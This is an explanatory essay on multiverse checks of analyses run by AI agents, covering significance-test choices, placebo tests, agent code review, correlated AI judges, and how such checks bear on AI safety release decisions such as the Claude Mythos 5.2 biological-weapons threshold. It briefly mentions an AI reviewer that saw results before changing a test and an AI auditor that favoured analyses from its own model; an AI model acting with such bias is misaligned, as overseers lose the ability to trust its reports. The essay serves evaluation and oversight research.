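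Suppose a government gives a program to three of six towns, chosen at random, and wants to know whether it raised employment. To use randomization inference, the analyst assumes that the program affected no town. Each town's employment would then have been the same whichever three were chosen, so the analyst can recalculate the difference in employment between the two groups for all 20 possible choices and see how unusual the real difference is. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that this test is exact even in small samples. It can still be uninformative, because with 20 possible choices the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however well the program worked.

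The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the same three towns as the treated group. The analyst fits a model in which the program's coefficient is zero, takes the differences between the data and the model's predictions, randomly flips their signs town by town, and re-estimates the effect many times. The p-value measures how often ordinary variation between towns would produce an estimate this large if the true coefficient were zero. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that randomization inference instead changes which groups count as treated.

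Neither test is right for every purpose. If the program helped some towns and hurt others equally, its average effect would be zero, but the assumption that it affected nobody would be false. Critics have long thought that assumption too extreme to be worth testing, and *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) quotes a 1935 critic who called it "uninteresting and academic". When there are few groups, the bootstrap seems to need them to resemble one another closely, according to *Randomization Inference* (2024).

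On Paper H, the choice of test reversed the verdict. None of the first run's 180 specifications was significant under randomization inference (the smallest p-value was 0.120), while 38% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 120 specifications supported the claim under the bootstrap. The two grids also differed, so the test may not explain the whole gap. The paper's own specification gives a cleaner comparison, with a p-value of 0.229 under randomization inference and below 0.05 under the bootstrap.

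GPT-6 Astra favored the bootstrap and rated the randomization test questionable because the test doesn't isolate the quantity in the claim. Presumably, this is because the test assumes no effect on anyone, which rules out both an overall effect and a difference between subgroups, so a significant result could reflect either. Two of the three models therefore favored the bootstrap, but both are from OpenAI.

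One of the first run's checks suggests that the majority is wrong to be reassured. The agents redrew the random assignment many times with no treatment effect built in, and the published specification still produced, on average, about four-fifths of the published estimate. The subgroups had differed before the treatment, and the specification didn't fully adjust for this. The bootstrap compares the estimate with zero, which is the wrong baseline for a specification that gives a large estimate even when there is no treatment effect. Once the agents adjusted for the earlier difference, the false effect disappeared, and the estimate from the actual assignment fell by about 40% and was far from significant. Asking more models to vote on the test wouldn't have revealed this.

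### A test that changed during the check

During the first run on Paper A, a change to the test altered its result. The agents pretended that the policy had started on other dates and measured how far the real date stood out. Each estimate used data from a window around its date, and for most of the nearby false dates, that window included the real date. Those false dates therefore picked up part of the real effect, which made the real date stand out less.

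During code review, the agents moved the false dates farther away. The p-value for the median estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.035, and the p-value for the share of specifications with a significant positive effect fell from 0.12 to 0.006.

The reason for the move is sound, and would have been even if the p-values had risen. But the reviewing agent could see the grid's results, so we can't know whether it would have found the same flaw if the first p-value had been 0.01.

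GPT-6 Astra rejected the test altogether. Comparing the policy's real start date with false ones makes sense if the policy could just as easily have started on any of them, but nobody had drawn the date at random. GPT-6 Astra also rated the alternative on the list, a bootstrap that resamples blocks of data, as questionable, and it did not approve any p-value. Gao and Xiao accept that using their test is one defensible choice and that the joint significance depends on it. The direction of the effect does not depend on the test, and 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were also positive.

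### Survivors that fail a placebo test

Paper J's 47% survival rate is based on 91 specifications, but 90 of them also show an "effect" before the treatment. If the validator had counted only specifications that passed this placebo test as support, the rate would have been 0.5%.

The comparison group explains part of the problem. The original analysis weighted the untreated observations to resemble the treated ones, and a single observation received nearly all the weight. Limiting that weight reduced the estimate to 70–90% of its original size. The only approach that did well on the placebo test compared the same units over time. It found almost no effect in the repaired data (p = 0.76), and only one of its 96 specifications supported the claim.

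GPT-5.6 Sol's run had a survival rate of 0%, and its version of the published analysis also found almost no effect (p = 0.81). Gao and Xiao reasonably count this as an agreement because both runs cast doubt on the effect. But anyone who compared only the survival rates, 47% and 0%, would have thought the runs contradicted each other.

A safety evaluator could run a similar placebo test on the analysis of a new safeguard by comparing two batches of answers collected before the safeguard was turned on. If the analysis finds a drop in harmful answers between those batches, a drop after the safeguard is turned on is weak evidence that the safeguard works, even if the drop appears with every judge model and scoring rule.

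### Does review bring agreement?

In the pilot with 150 agents, two AI reviewers scored each report and wrote criticisms. The agents then revised their work, and 42% of them changed a measure. But the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved toward the median and 36% moved away from it.

The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Where they converged on a type of measure, the spread among those using it fell by 80% to 99%, but much of this drop came from imitation. Of the agents that had measured market efficiency with correlations, 71% switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument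 for either unit, most of the switches should have gone in one direction.

The spread among Menkveld and colleagues' human teams shrank over the stages of review. The teams also saw top-rated papers, so part of their convergence could be imitation.

Reviewing code worked much better than reviewing methods. In the assessments of the ten management papers, the reviewing agent found five blocking errors and 41 other major ones. The implementing agent had to fix each error or rebut it in writing, and no paper needed more than one round of fixes. The reviewing agent caught the mislabeled randomization test and the contaminated placebo test before a person reviewed the same files. Code review also revealed Paper J's placebo failures.

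Such a gate can leave serious problems unresolved, as it did in the larger finance study. The first round of review found 67 critical errors in 49 papers, and the agents resolved all of them. But 108 less severe but still serious findings were unresolved at the end, and 14 of those could change estimates. This was partly by design, because after the first round a serious finding led to another fix only if the reviewer had also found a critical one.

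The difference probably arises because code reviewers can check the script against the approved list. If the list specifies one test and the script runs another, two competent reviewers should agree that this is an error. The pilot's reviewers had no such standard for deciding whether "volume" means dollars or shares. Code review can establish that the agents ran the approved analyses, but a badly chosen test will still pass if it is coded correctly.

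### Limiting the validator's discretion

Rulings made before anyone sees the results protect only the choices they cover. In the finance study, the validator had to write down the test's name and its settings, including the random seed. Paper A shows why the settings matter. If someone later finds a real flaw, the analyst should still correct it but report the results from before and after the correction, as Gao and Xiao did.

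Published papers also make it hard to keep a validator ignorant of the results. Gao and Xiao barred their agents from reading critiques and reanalyses of the finance papers, but the models had probably seen most of the papers, and some of the critiques, in training. A developer's unpublished evaluation would avoid this problem. Rulings made before the results are known can still be wrong, and a test chosen in advance for Paper H would have been as disputed as one chosen afterwards.

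Separate agents propose and judge the options, so no agent judges its own list. In the ten assessments, however, both agents ran on Claude Opus 5, so they probably shared its blind spots. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor, for example, rejected analyses least often when they came from the model it ran on.

Validators from several vendors should help, but by less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On average the three were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

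n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. The result was almost the same on a set of safety-related answers, where the correlation was 0.60. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges when they classified how one sentence relates to another. When all nine gave the same label, it matched the majority of human annotators 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

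Choosing between answers or labels differs from choosing a significance test, so these figures may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that unanimous approval from several vendors' models is fairly weak evidence that a ruling is right. Disagreement is more useful because it shows which rulings need an argument. Settling disagreements by majority vote would bring back the problem of how to weight similar options. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the survival rate under each disputed ruling, which for Paper H means both 0% and 38%.

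Human sign-off is the remaining safeguard. In the ten assessments, people approved the description of each paper's main claim before the run and checked the final report, but they didn't change any of the agents' verdicts on options. Reviewing all 1,857 options carefully would take much of the time that automation is supposed to save. A statistician could instead rule on the significance test and the few options that validators dispute.

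Human reviewers miss many errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. It also reports that an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Human and AI reviewers may miss different things. For *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), four Claude agents reviewed 72 data analyses by graduate students and caught largely different problems from the human reviewers. The agents were particularly good at finding implementation errors, which fits the record of the code-review gate.

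Experts disagree about which test to use on a question like the one in Paper H, so an expert can't settle it. But human sign-off requires a named person to give reasons for the choice, and others can challenge those reasons. If that person works for the developer, they may still prefer the choice that lets the model pass.

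## Applying a multiverse check to a safety decision

A research paper can report a survival rate of 0% under one significance test and 38% under another, and leave the choice of test to readers. But a developer has to decide whether to release its model, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept or challenge that decision. Neither should just follow the majority of specifications, because the count depends on which options somebody listed. A spread of results is more useful when analysts can trace the disagreement to a particular choice. The developer can then gather evidence on that choice, add safeguards in the meantime, or acknowledge that the decision rests on a judgment.

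Most of the evidence for this approach comes from social science and finance. Neither the many-analysts experiments nor Gao and Xiao's multiverse checks used stored answers from a frontier model's safety evaluation, so the approach's value for release decisions is an inference.

### Three kinds of safety claim

How much a fork matters depends on what the developer claims. Suppose two models have harmful response rates of 6% and 8% under one judge model, and 12% and 16% under a harsher one. If the limit is 10%, switching to the harsher judge moves both models from passing to failing, but the first still looks safer than the second.

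| Claim | Result that supports it | Choices most likely to undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below a risk threshold | The harmful rate is under the limit, allowing for sampling error | Definition of harm, strictness of the judge, effort put into prompting, counting of repeated attempts, the limit itself |
| One model is safer than another | Its rate is lower by more than chance would explain | Judge errors that differ between the models, unequal numbers of attempts, prompts tuned to one model |
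| A change made no difference | The whole confidence interval for the difference is inside a margin set beforehand | Too few test items, an insensitive judge, tasks that are too easy or too hard, choice of baseline |

Weak prompting is easy to overlook when a developer claims that a model is below a threshold. If the model fails a dangerous task because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time, rescoring the stored answers won't reveal that it could have succeeded. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such an update may be justified, and an evaluator can show its effect by applying both thresholds to the same results.

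A claim that one model is safer than another can still hold if the judge is too harsh on both. The claim is less reliable if the judge makes different errors on the two models, or if one model produces more garbled output.

The claim that a change made no difference needs a different definition of survival. With few test items, comparisons are rarely statistically significant, so an evaluator who counts "not significant" as support will get a high survival rate from a very weak test. Suppose a model's harmful rate is 7% before an update and 8% after it, with 200 answers each time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −4 to +6 points. If the developer had decided beforehand that only a change of less than 3 points was acceptable (an equivalence margin), this result would not support the claim. With the same one-point rise, the developer would need about 1,300 independent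 answers from each version to support it.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

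Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains the two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty".

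The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main biology results from the new model's system card. They come from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
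| Feasibility | No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 | Graders decide what is feasible |
| Time saved | Reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Graders estimate the length of work that nobody did |
| Need for the model | 13 of 16 people in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it | Participants imagine working without it |
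| Quality of reasoning | The model overrated minor variations on existing work and cited literature of shallow relevance | Anthropic decides how serious these failures are |
| Threshold | Not crossed | Anthropic weighs all of the above |

Anthropic stated several of its choices, including the time limit, the feasibility scale and the model used for comparison. Mowshowitz points out that it did not state the trigger, and he asks what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold. Rerunning the analysis would also require each grader's scores, the weights in the composite score that ranked the reports, and the rule for combining different kinds of evidence.

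The conclusion looks robust to the choice of averaging method. If no report scored above 3 for feasibility, no mean, median or worst case calculated from those scores can be above 3. An AI analyst could run hundreds of such specifications without changing the conclusion.

The choice of outcome matters more. Time saved rose by almost 80% from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, if the two exercises were comparable, while feasibility stayed low. Low feasibility and poor judgment seem more relevant to CB-2, since someone could save weeks of reading and still not have a workable plan. The participants' own statements are weaker evidence in either direction, because METR's first trial of AI coding help found that people's impressions of AI's effect can be far from the measured effect.

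Better tools could also have raised the scores. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. Reanalyzing the submitted reports cannot show what the teams would have achieved without those problems.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, raised a similar concern about a test of RNA sequence design. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), which the review prices at $50. People could spend two or three hours, and the review puts the pay of comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources and asks Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. A larger budget would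 be a useful specification to add, but it would need new runs.

According to the same review, the Mythos 5.1 decision may have depended too much on a few people. The review reports that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Leaving out one grader at a time would show whether a single person's scores decided the result. It wouldn't show whether a different group of experts would have reached a different result, which is the kind of disagreement that many-analysts experiments measure.

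The review nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees about Mythos 5.2. This is some reassurance, though both relied largely on evidence Anthropic chose to publish. Nothing in that evidence suggests that a different way of combining the scores would reverse the decision. It is harder to say how much the decision depends on the graders and tools.

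Mowshowitz thinks the results show a modest improvement, but his main doubt is whether this method will catch a sudden jump in a later model in advance. Small improvements can also add up unnoticed when evaluators judge each model only against the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 relies partly on such a comparison. It says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. If a developer treated every rise of up to 20% as no real change, five releases in a row could raise a score to about 2.5 times its starting value. Also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one would reveal the total increase.

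### Twenty-four specifications from two sets of runs

The invented developer's chat model, whose harmful rate must be below 10%, can illustrate a complete check. Suppose the team now collects 200 answers to plain requests and 200 to requests reworded as a persistent user might write them. Three scorers, A, B and C, judge every answer. The team either drops unparsed answers or counts them as harmful, and it averages either over all requests or within each type of harm first. Three scorers and two options each for prompting, unparsed answers and averaging make 24 specifications, but only the prompting fork requires new runs of the tested model.

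The model passes in 20 specifications and fails in four. All four failures occur when scorer C judges the answers to the persistent prompts.

| Fork | Survival rate under each option | Invalidation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer (A, B, C) | 100%, 100%, 50% | 50 points |
| Prompting (plain, persistent) | 100%, 67% | 33 points |
| Unparsed answers (drop, count as harmful) | 83%, 83% | 0 points |
| Averaging (all requests, by type of harm) | 83%, 83% | 0 points |

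The overall survival rate is 83%. Adding a near-copy of scorer A or scorer C would change that figure but leave the scorer fork's invalidation rate at 50 points. The invalidation rate is therefore a better guide to what the team should do next, which is to find out whether scorer C is right.

Suppose all three scorers flag the same 12 answers to the persistent prompts, scorer C flags another 15, and four answers are unparsed. The team should have people label those 15 without telling them which scorer flagged them or how many would change the verdict. With a plain average over all requests, the results would be:

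- If three or fewer of the 15 are harmful, the model passes under both rules for unparsed answers.
- If four to seven are harmful, it passes when the team drops the unparsed answers and fails when it counts them as harmful.
- If eight or more are harmful, it fails under both rules.

An invalidation rate of zero therefore doesn't mean a fork will never matter. The treatment of unparsed answers made no difference while the scorers disagreed so widely, but it could decide the result once people settle that disagreement, so the team should read the four unparsed answers too.

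Labeling only the disputed answers would also miss any harmful answers that all three scorers marked safe. All three marked 169 of the answers to the persistent prompts safe. If people read a random 50 of these and found nothing harmful, as many as eight harmful ones could plausibly remain among the other 119. Those eight and the 12 that every scorer flagged would bring the rate to 10%, even if scorer C had been wrong about all 15. With so few answers, the team should read them all. An evaluator with 20,000 answers would need a larger random sample of those that every scorer marked safe.

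The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the developer thinks wrongly releasing a model is 20 times as bad as needlessly delaying one, it should release only when the chance that the model is over the limit is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. That chance depends mainly on how likely scorer C is to be right about the disputed answers, and it isn't the same as the share of specifications that fail (17%). Reading 19 answers is a very small burden compared with either mistake.

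The 24 specifications also share two sets of answers. If the tested model happened to respond unusually safely to the persistent prompts, all 12 specifications that use those answers would make it look safer than it is. The team would have to collect the answers again to see how much the results vary by chance.

When a disagreement can't be settled in time, a developer has more options than releasing the model or withholding it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for novel weapons with Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. The post proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. The hypothetical developer could decide in advance to tighten safeguards if the scorers disagree, and keep them tight until people have labeled the disputed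 answers. That only makes sense if the safeguards work against the persistent users who caused the disputed results.

### What to fix in advance

The developer should first write down which of the three claims it is making and what would count as support. For a threshold claim, that means specifying the definition of harm, the limit, the kind of user and the number of attempts that user gets.

The plan should then list every fork, its options and the reasons for them, including the exact prompts, the judge models' versions and settings, and the random seeds. It should also set rules for handling surprises. These might require people to label disputed answers whenever one scorer reverses the verdict, and limit reruns to technical failures that the plan defines. They should also require the team to report the figures before and after any correction, as Gao and Xiao did for Paper A.

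Preregistration is difficult when test items are dangerous to publish. A developer could instead give its plan to an outside auditor and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor could then use the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't altered the plan. But a developer could hash ten different plans and later reveal only the one that gave a pass, so someone else has to keep count of the plans.

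A published risk threshold works as a partial preregistration. Anthropic knows from CB-2 what kind of ability to look for before it tests a model, but if Mowshowitz is right that the trigger is unclear, it still has to decide after seeing the results what counts as meeting the threshold. For expert-graded exercises, a developer could choose a feasibility score in advance that would require at least a second panel of graders. The score needn't decide the release by itself, and experts could still argue that it was misleading.

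### What to disclose, and to whom

Readers need the prompts given to the tested model, the judges and any AI analyst, along with the model versions and scaffolds. They also need to know how many runs the developer started, why it discarded any of them, and which options validators rejected. If a validator had rejected scorer C before the check began, the invented model would have passed in all 16 remaining specifications, and the report would have shown a survival rate of 100%. Readers could judge whether that exclusion was justified only if the report disclosed it.

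Some of this can't be public in a biology evaluation, because detailed tasks and successful answers could help an attacker. An outside assessor can review that material in confidence and publish conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends at least this, with the assessor given all the non-public data behind the decision and answers to follow-up questions. It notes that Anthropic gave outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

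It matters who runs the check, because the choices left open after a plan is written tend to favor whoever makes them. A developer hoping for a pass might look hard for mistakes in scorer C but not in scorers A and B. An outsider who starts the runs can make sure that none are dropped, and can examine passes and failures equally closely. Outsiders can also prefer one result, for example because they want a reputation for finding problems, so they should publish a plan too.

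Outside testing can also be more or less independent. METR (2026) tested whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, under an unpaid agreement and with some information supplied by Anthropic. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states all this at the top of the summary, so readers can take it into account. Outsiders who run a multiverse check should likewise state who chose the forks, who could see the raw answers and who could change the report.

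Developers could also use AI to review their own evaluations. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may catch errors, but a model from another company would be better for checking a disputed ruling, because an AI auditor may favor work like its own.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is more useful for running tests than for making decisions like the one on Mythos 5.2. The NAAIMES document gives no rule for interpreting results. It also leaves evaluations of AI agents out of scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to other texts on agents, including NIST's AI 800-2.

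NIST's AI 800-2 still appears to be the draft that was open for comment until March 31, 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, which don't include exercises where experts grade the work of people using a model, like the one for Mythos 5.2. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a public comment on the draft, explains that the first two practices ask evaluators to define clear objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. Those are good first steps for a multiverse check too, since evaluators can't list defensible options until they know what the evaluation should measure. The comment also notes that the draft focuses on capabilities, and urges NIST to widen its scope and treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy.

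A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with sampling error. NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases the mixed models measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A developer could use them within each of the 24 specifications, but a more precise interval around scorer A's rate wouldn't show whether scorer A or scorer C was right.

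The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further on outside scrutiny. Its safety and security chapter asks developers that sign it for rigorous, reproducible evaluations and, with some exceptions, for independent external evaluators. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The card says that outside testers' input contributes to risk determinations and launch decisions, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Reproducibility alone wouldn't solve the invented developer's problem, because another team could reproduce any one of the 24 specifications exactly without checking the other 23. A regulator that wanted to know whether the verdict depended on the scorer would also have to ask for the other specifications or for the stored answers.
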